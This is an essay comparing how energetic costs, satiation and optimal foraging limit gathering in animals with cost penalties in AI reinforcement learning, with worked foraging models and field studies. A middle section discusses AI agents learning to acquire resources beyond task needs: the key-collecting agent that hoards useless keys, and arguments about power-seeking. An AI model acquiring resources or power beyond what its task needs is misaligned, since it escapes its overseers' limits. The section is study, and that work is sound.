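# Energetic cost, satiation and optimal foraging as limits on acquisitiveness in animals, and the comparison with cost penalties in AI training

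## What is being compared

Many animals stop gathering food while food is still available. The honeybee is a well-studied example. A worker carries nectar in her crop, an expandable pouch in the abdomen, and often returns to the hive with it only partly full. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, trained twelve marked bees to feed at three artificial flowers 30 metres from their hive. Each flower held one microlitre of sugar solution and was refilled after every visit, so the supply never declined. The experimenters used a sliding cover to set how long a bee had to fly between flowers, from about 4 seconds for some bees to about 50 for others. A full crop took roughly 55 visits. Bees that collected energy as fast as possible would have filled up under nearly all of these conditions. The loads they took instead fitted the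 goal of bringing home the most energy per unit of energy spent. With 20 seconds between flowers, a bee with that goal does best to leave after 19 visits.

A brake is anything that makes an animal or an artificial agent stop acquiring before it has taken all it could. Animals have several. Whether AI systems can have them too matters in practice, because developers train many of these systems with numerical rewards, and some researchers expect such training to produce a habit of gathering resources with no obvious stopping point. Developers can reduce the reward according to how much time, energy or computation the agent uses. The question is whether this penalty can restrain an artificial agent as the costs of foraging restrain a bee, or whether animals' restraint depends on things that training does not supply.

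### Fitness, function and mechanism

Natural selection requires three conditions, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 and Arthur (2026) quotes in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. Individuals in a population must differ in form, physiology or behaviour, those differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in these traits. When all three conditions hold, traits that help individuals leave descendants become more common over the generations.

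Fitness is an animal's capacity to leave descendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology treat an individual's fitness as a probabilistic disposition, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A very fit animal can therefore still die without offspring through bad luck. Philosophers still dispute the exact formula, partly because having more young does not always make an animal fitter. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may lose the whole brood, where a smaller brood would have lived. Variation between years also matters. If each member of one line leaves two offspring every year, the line grows fourfold in two years, while a line that alternates between one and three has the same yearly average but grows only threefold. Food, and the energy and risk an animal spends to get it, therefore matter to selection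 only so far as they affect its capacity to leave descendants.

Biologists distinguish two kinds of answer to the question "Why did the bee leave early?" The functional, or ultimate, explanation is the reason bees that left early in the past had more descendants, or colonies with more descendants, than bees that stayed. The mechanistic, or proximate, explanation is whatever in the bee's body and nervous system sends her home after this flower and not the next one. Both can be true at once, and knowing one does not establish the other.

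Schmid-Hempel and his colleagues proposed that honeybees return with partly filled crops to save energy. Nectar is heavy, and by their estimate each extra milligram raises the energy used in flight by about one percent. A worker also seems able to do only a limited amount of flying, because her flight metabolism degenerates with use until she can no longer forage. If a hive can raise only so many workers in a season, it collects more when each of them gets the most out of every calorie she burns. A bee does not need to calculate a ratio to do this. Moffatt's *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reported that bees carrying the same weight of nectar burned more energy when the feeder flowed faster, which Moffatt attributed to a motivational drive that depends on how rich the source is. This drive is a possible mechanism for the partial load, but the finding also casts doubt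 on the energy-saving explanation. If the load does not determine how much energy flight uses, a lighter load saves little, and Moffatt suggested that bees come home early to exchange information at the hive. None of these researchers disputes that foraging uses a lot of energy. *Honeybee economics* (Stabentheiner and Kovac, 2016) attributes the very high energy use to bees keeping their bodies warm throughout a trip. The partial load is well established, but its explanation is contested, as is common in this field.

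The distinction between mechanism and function matters for any attempt to copy animal restraint. A mechanism can keep working the same way after the conditions that gave it its function are gone, and an animal's behaviour in a new environment follows the mechanism.

### Reinforcement learning and the cost penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and feedback. The program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. It then receives a new state and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. The rule the agent uses to choose actions is its policy. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the aim as finding a policy that collects the greatest total reward over the long run. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The training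 algorithm gradually changes these numbers so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can be the agent. The reward may then come from an automatic check on the answer, or from a second network trained on human judgements of good and bad replies, an arrangement that *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats reinforcement learning as the basis of today's reasoning models, so the method's effects on a policy are directly relevant to current systems.

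During training, rewards change an AI system's parameters. Deployment is the period afterwards, when people use the system. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume a clean break between the two and observe that developers do commonly stop training at some point. After that, the system no longer receives rewards or any penalties included in them, but the habits it learned remain in its parameters. In this respect a deployed system is rather like a living bee, which carries the results of selection on its ancestors.

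A cost penalty is a term that the designer subtracts from the reward to account for the time, energy, computation, actions or resources used. In the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a simulated two-dimensional robot learns to run. Its reward at each step is its forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques at its six joints, where each torque lies between −1 and 1. The penalty is 0.15 for half torque on all six joints and 0.6 for full torque. Going from half to full therefore raises the reward for that step only if it adds more than 0.45 metres per second. The designer can change the point at which more effort stops being worthwhile by changing the 0.1.

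Penalties for language models follow the same pattern, though the details matter. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains a model to plan the making of a chemical by working backwards from the target to simpler building blocks. A complete plan scores 1.0. Each use of the search tool after the twentieth deducts 0.02, up to a total of 0.3, so searches beyond the thirty-fifth add no further penalty. Very long plans incur a similar penalty. A successful plan still scores at least 0.4 before small deductions for faulty tool use, while failure scores −1.0, so if faults are rare the model never gains by giving up to save searches. *Translate-R1* (2026) compares several ways of penalizing a model for using a translation tool. The simplest deducts the same amount for every call, whether or not the model needs the tool for that language. Another applies the penalty only after the model has repeatedly answered correctly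 without help.

### Why training might reinforce gathering

Penalties like these are mostly there to save time and money. The wider interest in limits on acquisitiveness comes from a worry about what a policy learns besides its task. Ngo and his co-authors start from the rule of thumb that, all else equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes along with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so if a policy has to acquire them to succeed in one task after another, training could reinforce the acquiring itself. They compare this with the human desire for social approval, which went along with reproductive success in small ancestral groups and now extends to strangers across the world.

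In a toy experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent received reward for opening boxes, each of which took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so an agent that picked up every key it could find did well. During testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept competently collecting keys, though most were of no further use to it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. This argument does not depend on how a system was trained. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in 2021. They defined a state's power as its average value across a wide range of reward functions, and proved that in a wide class of environments the best policies for randomly chosen rewards tend to move towards high-power states.

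How much follows from this is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal defences of the instrumental convergence thesis nor the theorems establish it in a form strong enough to support the conclusion that power-seeking AI is a major existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important kernel of truth in the thesis, but also finds that it makes no predictions in the many situations where the agent's options can't be ranked by power. The narrower claim, that training across many tasks that need a lot of resources can leave a habit of gathering more than the present task needs, assumes much less. The surplus keys show that something like this can happen, at least in a toy environment. A limit on acquisitiveness would be worth having even if only the narrower claim is true.

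### The correspondences under test

The comparison between animals and trained agents pairs natural selection with training, fitness with reward, and the metabolic cost of foraging with the cost penalty.

The comparison between natural selection and training has the best mathematical support. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) gives an equation for evolutionary change in the form of a learning rule, in which the genotype corresponds to a network's trainable weights and the loss (the error score that training reduces) is the negative of fitness. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Kucharavy and colleagues that a class of evolutionary algorithms, built on a model from population genetics, becomes equivalent in the limit to stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. These results concern how a population moves towards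 higher fitness or a network towards lower loss. The argument about limits on acquisitiveness is largely about what fitness and loss include, which these results leave open.

Selection works on a population that reproduces, while training usually alters a single network. Arthur addresses this mismatch with a broader category, cumulative selection, which requires only that a system varies, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state resembles the one before. Arthur illustrates this with a combination lock that has 23 lettered wheels. Someone who spins every wheel at random once a second would need about 10<sup>25</sup> years to hit a given phrase. If each correct letter stays in place once it comes up, the search takes about ten minutes, with one lock and no offspring. Arthur lists neural networks among the systems the account covers.

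Fitness and reward match less closely. David Silver and colleagues, who hold that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence, have suggested that reproductive success was one possible reward signal behind natural intelligence. *Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects this. It argues that evolution explores a space of traits and resources without maximizing any single quantity, not even resource consumption, because what counts as a resource depends on the circumstances. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) separates an outer loop, in which evolution shapes an innate reward function over generations, from an inner loop, in which each agent learns within its lifetime to maximize that reward. The reward function is aligned with evolution when an agent that maximizes it also maximizes its own fitness. In this framework, the reward in AI training could correspond either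 to fitness or to something like the relief of hunger, which does not always increase fitness.

In the last pair, the bee and the running robot both lose something when they exert themselves, but the size of the loss is determined differently. The designer of the robot's reward picks the number 0.1 used to calculate its loss. If Schmid-Hempel and his colleagues are right, the bee's loss from spending a calorie depends on how much flying a worker can still do in her life and how many workers her hive can raise.

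Biologists have explained animal restraint in three main ways. In the economic account, animals stop when further food is not worth the energy and time needed to get it. In the danger-based account, they hold back because predators make it risky both to feed and to carry fat. The physiological account describes the hormones and nerves that end a meal. The accounts overlap, as Brown (1988) showed in *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition*. Brown set out trays for desert rodents in Arizona, with three grams of millet mixed into three litres of sifted soil, and measured the seeds left after a night or a day. In Brown's model, a rodent that forages optimally leaves a tray when its harvest rate just balances the energy it burns, the danger it faces and the value of whatever else it could be doing.

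One view is that cost penalties in AI training can limit acquisitiveness as natural costs do in animals. The opposing view is that animal restraint depends on features that training lacks. *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, gives a version of the contrast behind the second view: evolution selects whole organisms that must keep themselves alive, whereas developers select parameters and designs for usefulness to people, much as breeders select cattle or dogs. The essay uses this contrast mainly to argue against the expectation that AI systems will have animal-like drives by default, so it bears on whether they would be acquisitive at all as well as on what would restrain them.

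## How costs decide when a forager should stop

The economic account of restraint assumes that animals maximize something. Gathering food takes time and burns energy, so an animal that maximizes its net gain will often leave food behind. A biologist building a foraging model has to choose a currency, the quantity the animal is assumed to maximize or minimize. In the classic models, the currency is net energy per minute, which is the energy the animal takes in minus the energy it burns, divided by the time it spends foraging.

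### Food not worth taking

In 1966, *American Naturalist* published back-to-back papers by Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka and by J. M. Emlen. Schoener, in *A Brief History of Optimal Foraging Ecology*, dates the field from these papers because both explained prey choice as an evolved tendency to maximize net energy gained per unit of feeding time. Pianka (1988), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that foraging theory "literally did not exist in 1965" and gave MacArthur most of the credit for weighing the costs of feeding against its profits.

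A small example shows how this produces restraint. A bird searching for caterpillars finds one every 4 minutes on average. Each takes a minute to eat and yields 10 joules, so the bird gains 10 joules every 5 minutes, or 2 joules a minute. It then finds a beetle that yields 3 joules and takes 2 minutes to crack open. Eating the beetle would be a gain, but the bird could expect to gain 4 joules in those 2 minutes by continuing to hunt caterpillars, so it should leave the beetle. If caterpillars become scarce and the bird finds one only every 9 minutes, they yield 1 joule a minute, and the bird should eat every beetle it finds. The number of beetles makes no difference to either decision. Diets should therefore narrow when good food is plentiful and widen when it is scarce, a result that Pianka considered exceedingly robust.

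This bird is choosy but never stops feeding. A forager has to decide when to stop if its food comes in patches, such as a berry bush or a clump of flowers, which it depletes as it feeds.

### The marginal value theorem

In 1976 Eric Charnov published a model of when a forager should leave one patch of food for the next. The forager meets patches one after another and can't feed while it travels between them. Its total gain from a patch eventually rises more and more slowly, because it eats the easy food first. The model also assumes that the forager knows how quickly patches run down and how far apart they are.

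Let g(t) be the energy a forager has taken from a patch after t minutes there, and let T be the average travel time between patches. One full cycle of travelling and feeding lasts T + t minutes, so the long-run rate of gain is

R(t) = g(t) / (T + t).

A very short stay gives a poor rate because the forager spends nearly all its time travelling. A very long one gives a poor rate because the forager spends its time picking over leftovers. The best stay lies between them, where the slope of R is zero. The slope is

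R′(t) = [g′(t)(T + t) − g(t)] / (T + t)²,

which is zero when

g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t).

The left side is the forager's current rate of energy gain, and the right side is its average rate over the whole cycle. Under this rule, called the marginal value theorem, a forager should leave a patch when its gain rate there falls to the average rate for the whole habitat. Staying longer raises the average while the patch yields more than that average, and lowers it once the patch yields less.

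Suppose that a patch holds G joules and that the forager has taken G·t/(t + h) of them after t minutes, where h is the time it needs to take half. The slope of this curve is G·h/(t + h)². Setting it equal to the average rate, which includes the travel time T between patches, gives h(T + t) = t(t + h). This reduces to t² = hT, so the best stay is √(hT). If h is 4 minutes and T is 9 minutes, the forager should leave after 6 minutes, when it has taken 60% of the food. With 100 joules in each patch, it gains 60 joules every 15 minutes, or 4 joules a minute, which is also its rate of gain in the patch at the moment it leaves.

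The forager could still get the other 40% of the food. But if it stayed 12 minutes in each patch, it would take 75 joules in 21 minutes, about 3.6 joules a minute, and end up with less overall.

How much food a forager leaves behind depends on how hard it is to reach the next patch. With a travel time of 1 minute, the best stay in this example is 2 minutes, and the forager takes only a third of the food. With a travel time of 36 minutes, it should stay 12 minutes and take three quarters. The formula for the best stay does not include the amount of food, G, so doubling the food in every patch would not change the stay. But a forager that occasionally comes across a patch with 50 joules instead of 100 should leave it after about 3 minutes, because the rate there falls sooner to 4 joules a minute.

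### When an energy cost moves the stopping point

So far the only cost has been time. Suppose that the animal also burns c joules a minute, and that it burns them at the same rate whether it is travelling or feeding. Over a cycle it spends c(T + t) joules, so its net rate is

[g(t) − c(T + t)] / (T + t) = g(t) / (T + t) − c.

The cost lowers the rate by the same amount for every possible stay, so it doesn't change which stay is best. In the example, a cost of 1 joule a minute reduces the forager's net gain from 4 joules a minute to 3, and a cost of 3 reduces it to 1. In both cases it should leave after 6 minutes with 60% of the food. The same is true of the choice between caterpillars and beetles. The textbook chapter *Optimal Foraging* subtracts the cost of searching as a single term at the end of the formula for the rate of gain, so the cost has no effect on which prey are worth taking.

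This result is easy to miss because we naturally expect an animal that uses more energy to get food to take less of it. It applies to any agent that maximizes a long-run average, so a flat penalty on every step would lower an artificial agent's score without making it leave any sooner.

An equal cost does matter if the animal can stop foraging. If resting is free, the forager in the example should forage when the cost is under 4 joules a minute and stay at home when it is higher. Below that threshold, the cost does not affect its behaviour. If resting also burns energy, only the extra cost of foraging counts. The effect is more gradual when there is only one patch and the alternative to feeding is rest. The animal then does best to feed until its gain rate drops to the extra cost of feeding. This takes 16 minutes if the extra cost is 1 joule a minute, by which time the animal has eaten 80%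 of the food, and 6 minutes if it is 4 joules a minute.

Predation risk affects when a forager should stop much as energy use does. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, simulated foragers that had to avoid both starvation and predators. When the risk per minute was the same in every patch and travel added none, animals that followed the marginal value theorem achieved 98% of the fitness of those that followed the best possible strategy. When Nonacs added a refuge with no food and no predators, animals following the best strategy spent 48% of their time there. Cutting the predation risk to a fifth of its original level hardly changed that figure.

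Costs also matter when they differ between activities. Flying usually takes more energy than picking seeds off the ground, and *The Loading Effect in Central Place Foraging Wheatears (Oenanthe oenanthe L.)*, on a small songbird that carries food back to its nest, points out that travel may take more energy per minute than feeding in a patch. If travelling uses 2 joules a minute more than feeding in the example, each journey uses an extra 18 joules, and the best stay rises from 6 minutes to about 7.8. If feeding uses 2 joules a minute more than travelling, the best stay falls to about 4.7 minutes, and the forager leaves 46% of the food instead of 40%. So an energy cost makes an animal leave a patch earlier only if it is higher for feeding than for whatever else the animal would be doing.

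### Giving-up density

Joel Brown's rule for when a rodent should leave a seed tray, from *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition*, brings these cases together. In symbols, the animal should leave when

H = C + P + MOC.

H is the harvest rate, C the energy cost of feeding, P the cost of danger, and MOC the missed opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative. Danger and missed opportunities have to be in the same units as food, so Brown's model expresses them as the energy the animal would give up to avoid them.

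The marginal value theorem covers the case where there are no predators and the only alternative to this patch is other patches. In the example above, the other patches offer 4 joules a minute before energy costs, or 4 − C after them. The quitting rate is then C + (4 − C), which is 4 whatever C is. A forager that burns one more joule a minute here would also burn one more elsewhere, so the missed opportunity shrinks by as much as the cost grows. If the alternative is sleeping in a burrow, the missed opportunity doesn't shrink as C grows, so a higher C makes the animal quit earlier.

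The giving-up density is the amount of food left in a patch when the forager quits it. Biologists can measure it easily and use it to estimate costs they cannot see. In the example patch, an animal that quits at a harvest rate of H joules a minute leaves 20√H joules. If energy, danger and missed opportunities cost 2, 1 and 1 joules a minute, it quits when its harvest rate falls to 4 joules a minute, leaving 40 joules. If a hawk starts hunting nearby and the danger cost rises from 1 to 6, it quits at 9 joules a minute and leaves 60 joules.

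Brown mixed the millet in the Arizona trays with soil so that a rodent's harvest rate would fall steadily as it fed, since the fewer seeds remain, the longer it has to dig for the next one. Footprints in the sifted soil identified the species that had visited. The amount of seed left differed consistently between species, between trays under bushes and trays in the open, and between dates and places. Nonacs reports that kangaroo rats and fox squirrels used patches less when either the danger or the missed opportunities increased, as Brown's model predicts. The marginal value theorem on its own does not predict this, since it counts only the net rate of food intake.

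The method works better for comparisons than for predictions. A researcher who moves a tray from a bush to open ground, and keeps everything else the same, can attribute the extra seeds left behind to danger. Predicting how many seeds a squirrel will leave requires values for P and MOC, which Nonacs considers hard to obtain. When several animals visit the same tray, the leftovers mostly reflect the most persistent one.

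### Do animals leave when they should?

The best-known early test is R. J. Cowie's 1977 experiment with great tits, small songbirds, in an aviary. All the patches started with the same amount of food, and Cowie varied the time and effort needed to travel between them. King and Marshall, in *Optimal foraging*, describe the experiment as classic support for the theorem because the birds stayed longer in patches when travel took longer. The textbook chapter uses it to show why energy use matters. A model that counted only the energy the birds took in underestimated how long they stayed, and a model that also subtracted the energy they burned travelling and searching came much closer. Subtracting the same amount of energy per minute for both activities wouldn't change the predicted best stay, so the improvement must come from travelling burning more energy per minute than searching.

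In nearly every species that biologists have tested, animals stay longer at a food patch when travel between patches is longer. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, knew of only two results that disagreed, and thought this might be the most general finding from modelling in behavioural and evolutionary ecology since the late 1960s. The models' exact predictions have been much less successful. When Stephens and John Krebs tabulated 125 studies of foraging models in 1986, they found only 11 clear quantitative fits. About 64% of those studies had not set out to test quantitative predictions, so 11 out of 125 is a harsh measure, but the record is still poor for a theory that can predict how many minutes an animal should stay.

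Animals that miss the predicted times also tend to err in the same direction, by staying too long. Nonacs surveyed 26 studies that compared actual stays with predicted ones. In 23 of them the animals deviated from the prediction, and in 19 of those they mostly stayed too long. Bluegill sunfish in one experiment stayed 4% to 157% longer than predicted. Cowie's tits sometimes left too early but more often stayed too long. Starlings came closest, with 11 of 12 birds in a 1994 laboratory study matching the predicted times.

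An animal that stays too long takes more from each patch than the theorem predicts, so the limit on its take per patch is weaker. But it isn't necessarily gathering more overall, because if the theorem's assumptions hold, it gets less food per hour than an animal that leaves on time.

Part of the explanation may be that staying too long reduces gains less than leaving too early. In the worked example, staying 3 minutes too long reduces the rate of gain by about 4%, while leaving 3 minutes too early reduces it by about 11%, so an animal unsure of the right moment does better to err on the long side. Green (1989), in *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory*, makes a related point using Steven Lima's experiment on wild downy woodpeckers. Lima set up 60 artificial trees, each a wooden dowel with 24 holes, and hid pieces of sunflower seed in some holes of some trees. Tape covered every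 hole, so a bird that found nothing in its first few holes had to decide whether the tree was empty. In the version Green analysed, the best policy was to give up after three empty holes. The birds' actual giving-up points varied a good deal, but Green estimated that they still came within 3.2% of the best possible payoff. A bird that searched every hole in every tree would have got about 42% less than the best.

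Nonacs has another explanation, that the theorem leaves out most of what an animal has to worry about. In the main simulations, a predator lay hidden in some of the patches. The longer a forager fed without being attacked, the more likely it was that the patch was safe, so staying was worth more than the food alone. Simulated animals that followed the marginal value theorem achieved 21% of the fitness of those that followed the best strategy when the goal was survival, and 78% when it was feeding young. In every set of conditions Nonacs tried, the best strategy was to stay at least as long as the theorem prescribes. This fits the direction of the errors in the 26 studies. But many of those studies took place in laboratories and aviaries with no predators, so for this explanation to apply, the animals would already have had to be cautious when they arrived.

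The theorem also describes a condition that the best stay meets without giving a procedure for leaving. Stephens warns against reading it as an instruction to measure the current rate and go when it matches the average. A real animal needs a rule it can follow, such as leaving after a fixed time, a fixed number of prey, or a certain time without a catch. Green cites work by Iwasa, Higashi and Yamamura that compared these three rules for a forager searching at random. If every patch holds the same number of prey, leaving after a fixed number of catches is best. If prey are scattered at random among the patches, a fixed time is best. If some patches are much richer than others, it is better to leave after a long enough wait without a catch, because the wait is evidence that the patch is poor. Starlings in some experiments stayed longer when their last journey had been long, although under the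 theorem the best stay depends on the average journey. A rule like this can keep an animal close to the best stay in the habitat where it evolved but do much worse in a different one.

### The charge that the theory cannot fail

Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov concluded in *Optimal foraging* (1977) that the available data supported the simple models "reasonably well", though they expected the models to need much modification. Critics later focused mainly on these modifications. In the late 1970s Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the assumption that every trait must be the product of natural selection, and UC Santa Cruz's *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses* credits them with setting off a burst of research in the field. In 1987 *Oikos* published G. J. Pierce and J. G. Ollason's "Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time", which argued that there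 is no reason to expect animals to behave optimally and no way to test whether they do.

The objection about testing is that when an animal departs from a model, the theorist can always add a constraint or change the currency until the behaviour comes out as optimal. The honeybees' partial loads, for example, fitted a model only after theorists changed the currency from energy gained per minute to energy gained per unit of energy spent. A critic might ask what load size would have counted as evidence that the bees were not maximizing anything.

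Green, following Stephens and Krebs, replies that theorists assume optimality and use these experiments only to test particular claims about the currency and the constraints. Many such claims have failed. The 1966 approach implies that an animal should always take a given type of prey or never take it, and experiments have consistently contradicted this. Green attributes the failure to the unrealistic assumption that animals can tell types of prey apart instantly and without mistakes. A new currency also leads to predictions beyond the data that suggested it. For the bees, one prediction is that heavier loads should take more energy to carry, which Moffatt's measurements put in doubt. Green thinks foraging theorists revise their models too little because they are afraid of being accused of patching them up.

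I think this reply works as a defence of the method.

If researchers assume optimality and never test it, however, good fits cannot show that animals stop early because they are maximizing, as the economic account of restraint claims. A simple habit, such as leaving after a long enough wait without a catch, could produce many of the same results.

Supporters and critics also count different things as evidence. Green notes that supporters point to general predictions that came true, such as the preference for more profitable prey, while critics point to exact predictions that failed. Stephens once argued firmly that animals maximize their rate of energy gain, but later claimed only that they tend to choose options that give more food in less time. King and Marshall accept the *Oikos* article's points as they apply to a narrow version of optimal foraging theory, but defend a wider version in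 which behaviour also depends on the animal's condition, its competitors and the dangers around it. They add that the original simple predictions often do better than those of later, more complicated models.

The evidence is strongest that the costs of getting food affect when animals stop, and weaker on exactly when they stop. Much of the disagreement about the exact point is over the currency, the quantity the animal is assumed to optimize. This matters because an animal that needs only a fixed amount of food each day has a different reason to stop from one that can use everything it gets.

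## Time minimizers and energy maximizers

The ecologist Thomas Schoener distinguished time-minimizing foragers from energy-maximizing ones in papers published in 1969 and 1971. A time minimizer meets a fixed energy need in as little time as possible. An energy maximizer takes in as much energy as it can in the time it has.

Once a time minimizer has met its energy need, more energy adds almost nothing to its fitness, but free time is valuable because the animal can use it to court, guard its young or hide. Belovsky (1986), in *Optimal foraging and community structure*, sets this need at the energy an animal must have to survive and replace itself with one surviving offspring. For an energy maximizer, more energy keeps adding to fitness, for example as milk or as winter fat, and free time adds little.

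Suppose food yields 5 kJ a minute, and an animal needs 300 kJ a day and has 120 minutes a day available to feed. A time minimizer feeds for 60 minutes and stops. If the food becomes twice as rich, it stops after 30. An energy maximizer feeds for all 120 minutes in both cases, so the richer food raises its intake from 600 to 1,200 kJ.

Both animals may still choose the same food. Feeding at the highest net rate is both the fastest way to collect 300 kJ and the way to gain the most energy in 120 minutes. Both types of bird should therefore ignore the beetles while caterpillars are common and, under the marginal value theorem, leave each patch at the same moment. An observer who recorded only what they ate and how long they spent at each bush could not tell them apart until one of them stopped feeding for the day.

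Many animals probably fall between time minimizers and energy maximizers. One such animal might always value a free minute the same, but value the next kilojoule only a quarter as much each time its intake for the day doubles. It would stop feeding when another minute of feeding is worth no more than a free minute. If it stops at 300 kJ on the poorer food, it would stop at about 424 kJ on the richer food.

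| Forager | Food yielding 5 kJ a minute | Food yielding 10 kJ a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Time minimizer | 60 minutes, 300 kJ | 30 minutes, 300 kJ |
| In between | 60 minutes, 300 kJ | 42 minutes, 424 kJ |
| Energy maximizer | 120 minutes, 600 kJ | 120 minutes, 1,200 kJ |

If the value of the next kilojoule fell by only half with each doubling of intake, the animal in the middle row would feed for 60 minutes on either food. Richer food therefore shortens feeding only when that value falls by more than half with each doubling. Whether anything comparable holds for artificial agents is a separate question.

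### When the gut fills first

The two types can prefer different foods if an animal's gut fills before its time runs out. Belovsky studied this in cottontail rabbits on the National Bison Range, a prairie reserve in Montana. A rabbit took about 1.6 minutes to crop a gram (dry weight) of grass, but only about 0.4 minutes to crop a gram of broad-leaved plants, which held slightly more energy. A time-minimizing rabbit should eat only broad-leaved plants, and about 20 minutes of cropping would cover its need. But these plants are watery, and a dry gram of them takes up about 60% more room in the gut than a dry gram of grass. A rabbit eating nothing else would fill its gut in about 90 minutes, but the rabbits fed for 236 minutes a day. With that much time, a rabbit can get more energy by replacing some of these plants with grass. Maximizing energy within both limits gives a diet of 38% grass,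 and the rabbits' actual diet that summer was 35% grass.

Belovsky built a model of this kind for fourteen plant-eating species, four grasshoppers and ten mammals. The heaviest, the bison, weighed about three million times as much as the lightest grasshopper. Belovsky determined what the animals ate by identifying plant fragments in their stomachs and droppings. The energy-maximizing models accounted for 99% of the variation between species in the share of grass in the diet, and the time-minimizing models for 50%. In 1980, a wetter year with more vegetation, cottontails switched to 80% grass, and marmots, which are large ground squirrels, went from 12% to 42%. The energy-maximizing models predicted 84% and 45% for that year, while the time-minimizing models predicted that neither species would eat any grass.

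This is good evidence about what the animals did while they fed, but weaker evidence about why they stopped, because Belovsky generally treated the time they spent feeding as the maximum time available. An animal that stopped early to watch for predators would still count as an energy maximizer with less time to feed. Belovsky acknowledges this and suggests that the two types may be the ends of a range. For the species Belovsky checked, a separate calculation based on climate and body heat gave feeding times close to the observed ones, so heat probably set much of the limit on feeding time.

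### Two studies of bison

For bison on the Montana reserve, grass provided more energy than broad-leaved plants both per minute and per unit of gut space. Time minimizers and energy maximizers should therefore both eat grass, and only feeding time can distinguish them. By Belovsky's figures, a bison could meet its energy need with about an hour of cropping and fill its gut in about 160 minutes. The animals cropped for 178 minutes a day, as energy maximizers would.

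Bergman, Fryxell and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the northern subspecies in *Foraging strategies of subarctic wood bison*. Wood bison graze on sedge, a grass-like plant that becomes harder to digest as it grows. They can crop tall sedge faster, but when the supply is unlimited they eat less of it in a day. From feeding trials, the researchers calculated that an energy maximizer should choose patches with 10 grams of sedge per square metre, while a time minimizer should choose patches with 279 grams. They then mowed stands of sedge at different times to create patches of varying density and watched where the bison grazed. The animals avoided patches below 120 grams and strongly preferred those with 156 and 219 grams, especially 219. These preferences are closer to the time minimizer's target, and the researchers found further support in published figures for how long wild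 bison spend cropping.

The patch choices show that wood bison prefer food they can eat quickly. Only the cropping times are evidence that the animals stop once they have met their need, and those times are hard to interpret without knowing how much energy a bison needs. Belovsky assumed twice the resting metabolic rate and described the figure as hypothetical. If bison need more than that, for instance to fatten for winter, a time minimizer would feed for longer and start to look like an energy maximizer. The two studies may differ as much over how much energy bison need as over the animals' goal.

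### What moves an animal along the range

Breeding can move an animal much closer to time minimizing. Belovsky found that during the autumn mating season, female pronghorn antelope and males that weren't breeding fed for about 218 minutes a day. Dominant males, which did most of the mating, averaged 84 minutes, close to the 69 minutes that a time minimizer would need. Belovsky observed only five dominant males, but the difference is large. They spent much of the rest of the day keeping rivals away from their females. Lower-ranking males that still tried to breed averaged 177 minutes, with wide variation. The mating season also led wood bison to stand more and feed less, as did large numbers of black flies, according to Melton, Larter and colleagues (1989) in *The Influence of Rut and Environmental Factors on the Behaviour*.

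By contrast, extra energy keeps its value for longer when an animal can use it to grow or can store it. Red squirrels hoard food in autumn, so they can keep gathering it long after their stomachs are full. *Behavioral classification of low‐frequency acceleration and temperature data*, which used motion sensors to classify the squirrels' behavior, found that they spent 32% of the day foraging in autumn and only 6% in winter. The time they spent eating hardly changed, at 15% and 16%.

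The value of food also changes with the seasons for animals that store fat. For *An application of upscaled optimal foraging theory using hidden Markov modelling* (2020), Beumer, Pohle and colleagues fitted GPS collars to 19 female muskoxen in northeast Greenland, where snow covers the ground for about nine months of the year. They used a statistical model to infer from hourly positions whether an animal was foraging, resting or moving to another area. In summer the muskoxen foraged for about 69% of the time and rested for 19%. They kept no daily schedule in the continuous daylight, and their behaviour changed little from year to year. The researchers concluded that the muskoxen were maximizing energy intake, which makes sense for animals that rely on summer fat to survive the winter and produce calves.

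In winter the muskoxen foraged for only 45% of the time, although the food was worse. A time minimizer should forage for longer in winter, because it needs more time to get the same energy from poorer food. The muskoxen may have needed longer to digest what they ate, or they may have been saving energy, as they rested more in deep snow, strong wind and severe cold. In the second case, foraging would use more energy than it supplied, so an energy maximizer would do better to rest. Hourly positions can't distinguish resting from chewing the cud, and the researchers did not check their classifications by watching the animals. The evidence against time minimizing also comes from a place with very few predators. Danger makes time away from food more valuable, so the same species might behave differently where wolves are common.

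Body size seems to matter less than these other factors, since all fourteen of Belovsky's species fed like energy maximizers in summer, but it does affect how an animal can forage. Hovering lets a hummingbird move quickly between flowers. Norberg (2021) notes in *To minimize foraging time, use high-efficiency, energy-expensive search and capture methods* that honeyeaters weigh about three times as much, so they use much more energy when hovering and almost always perch to feed.

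### Energy gained per unit of energy spent

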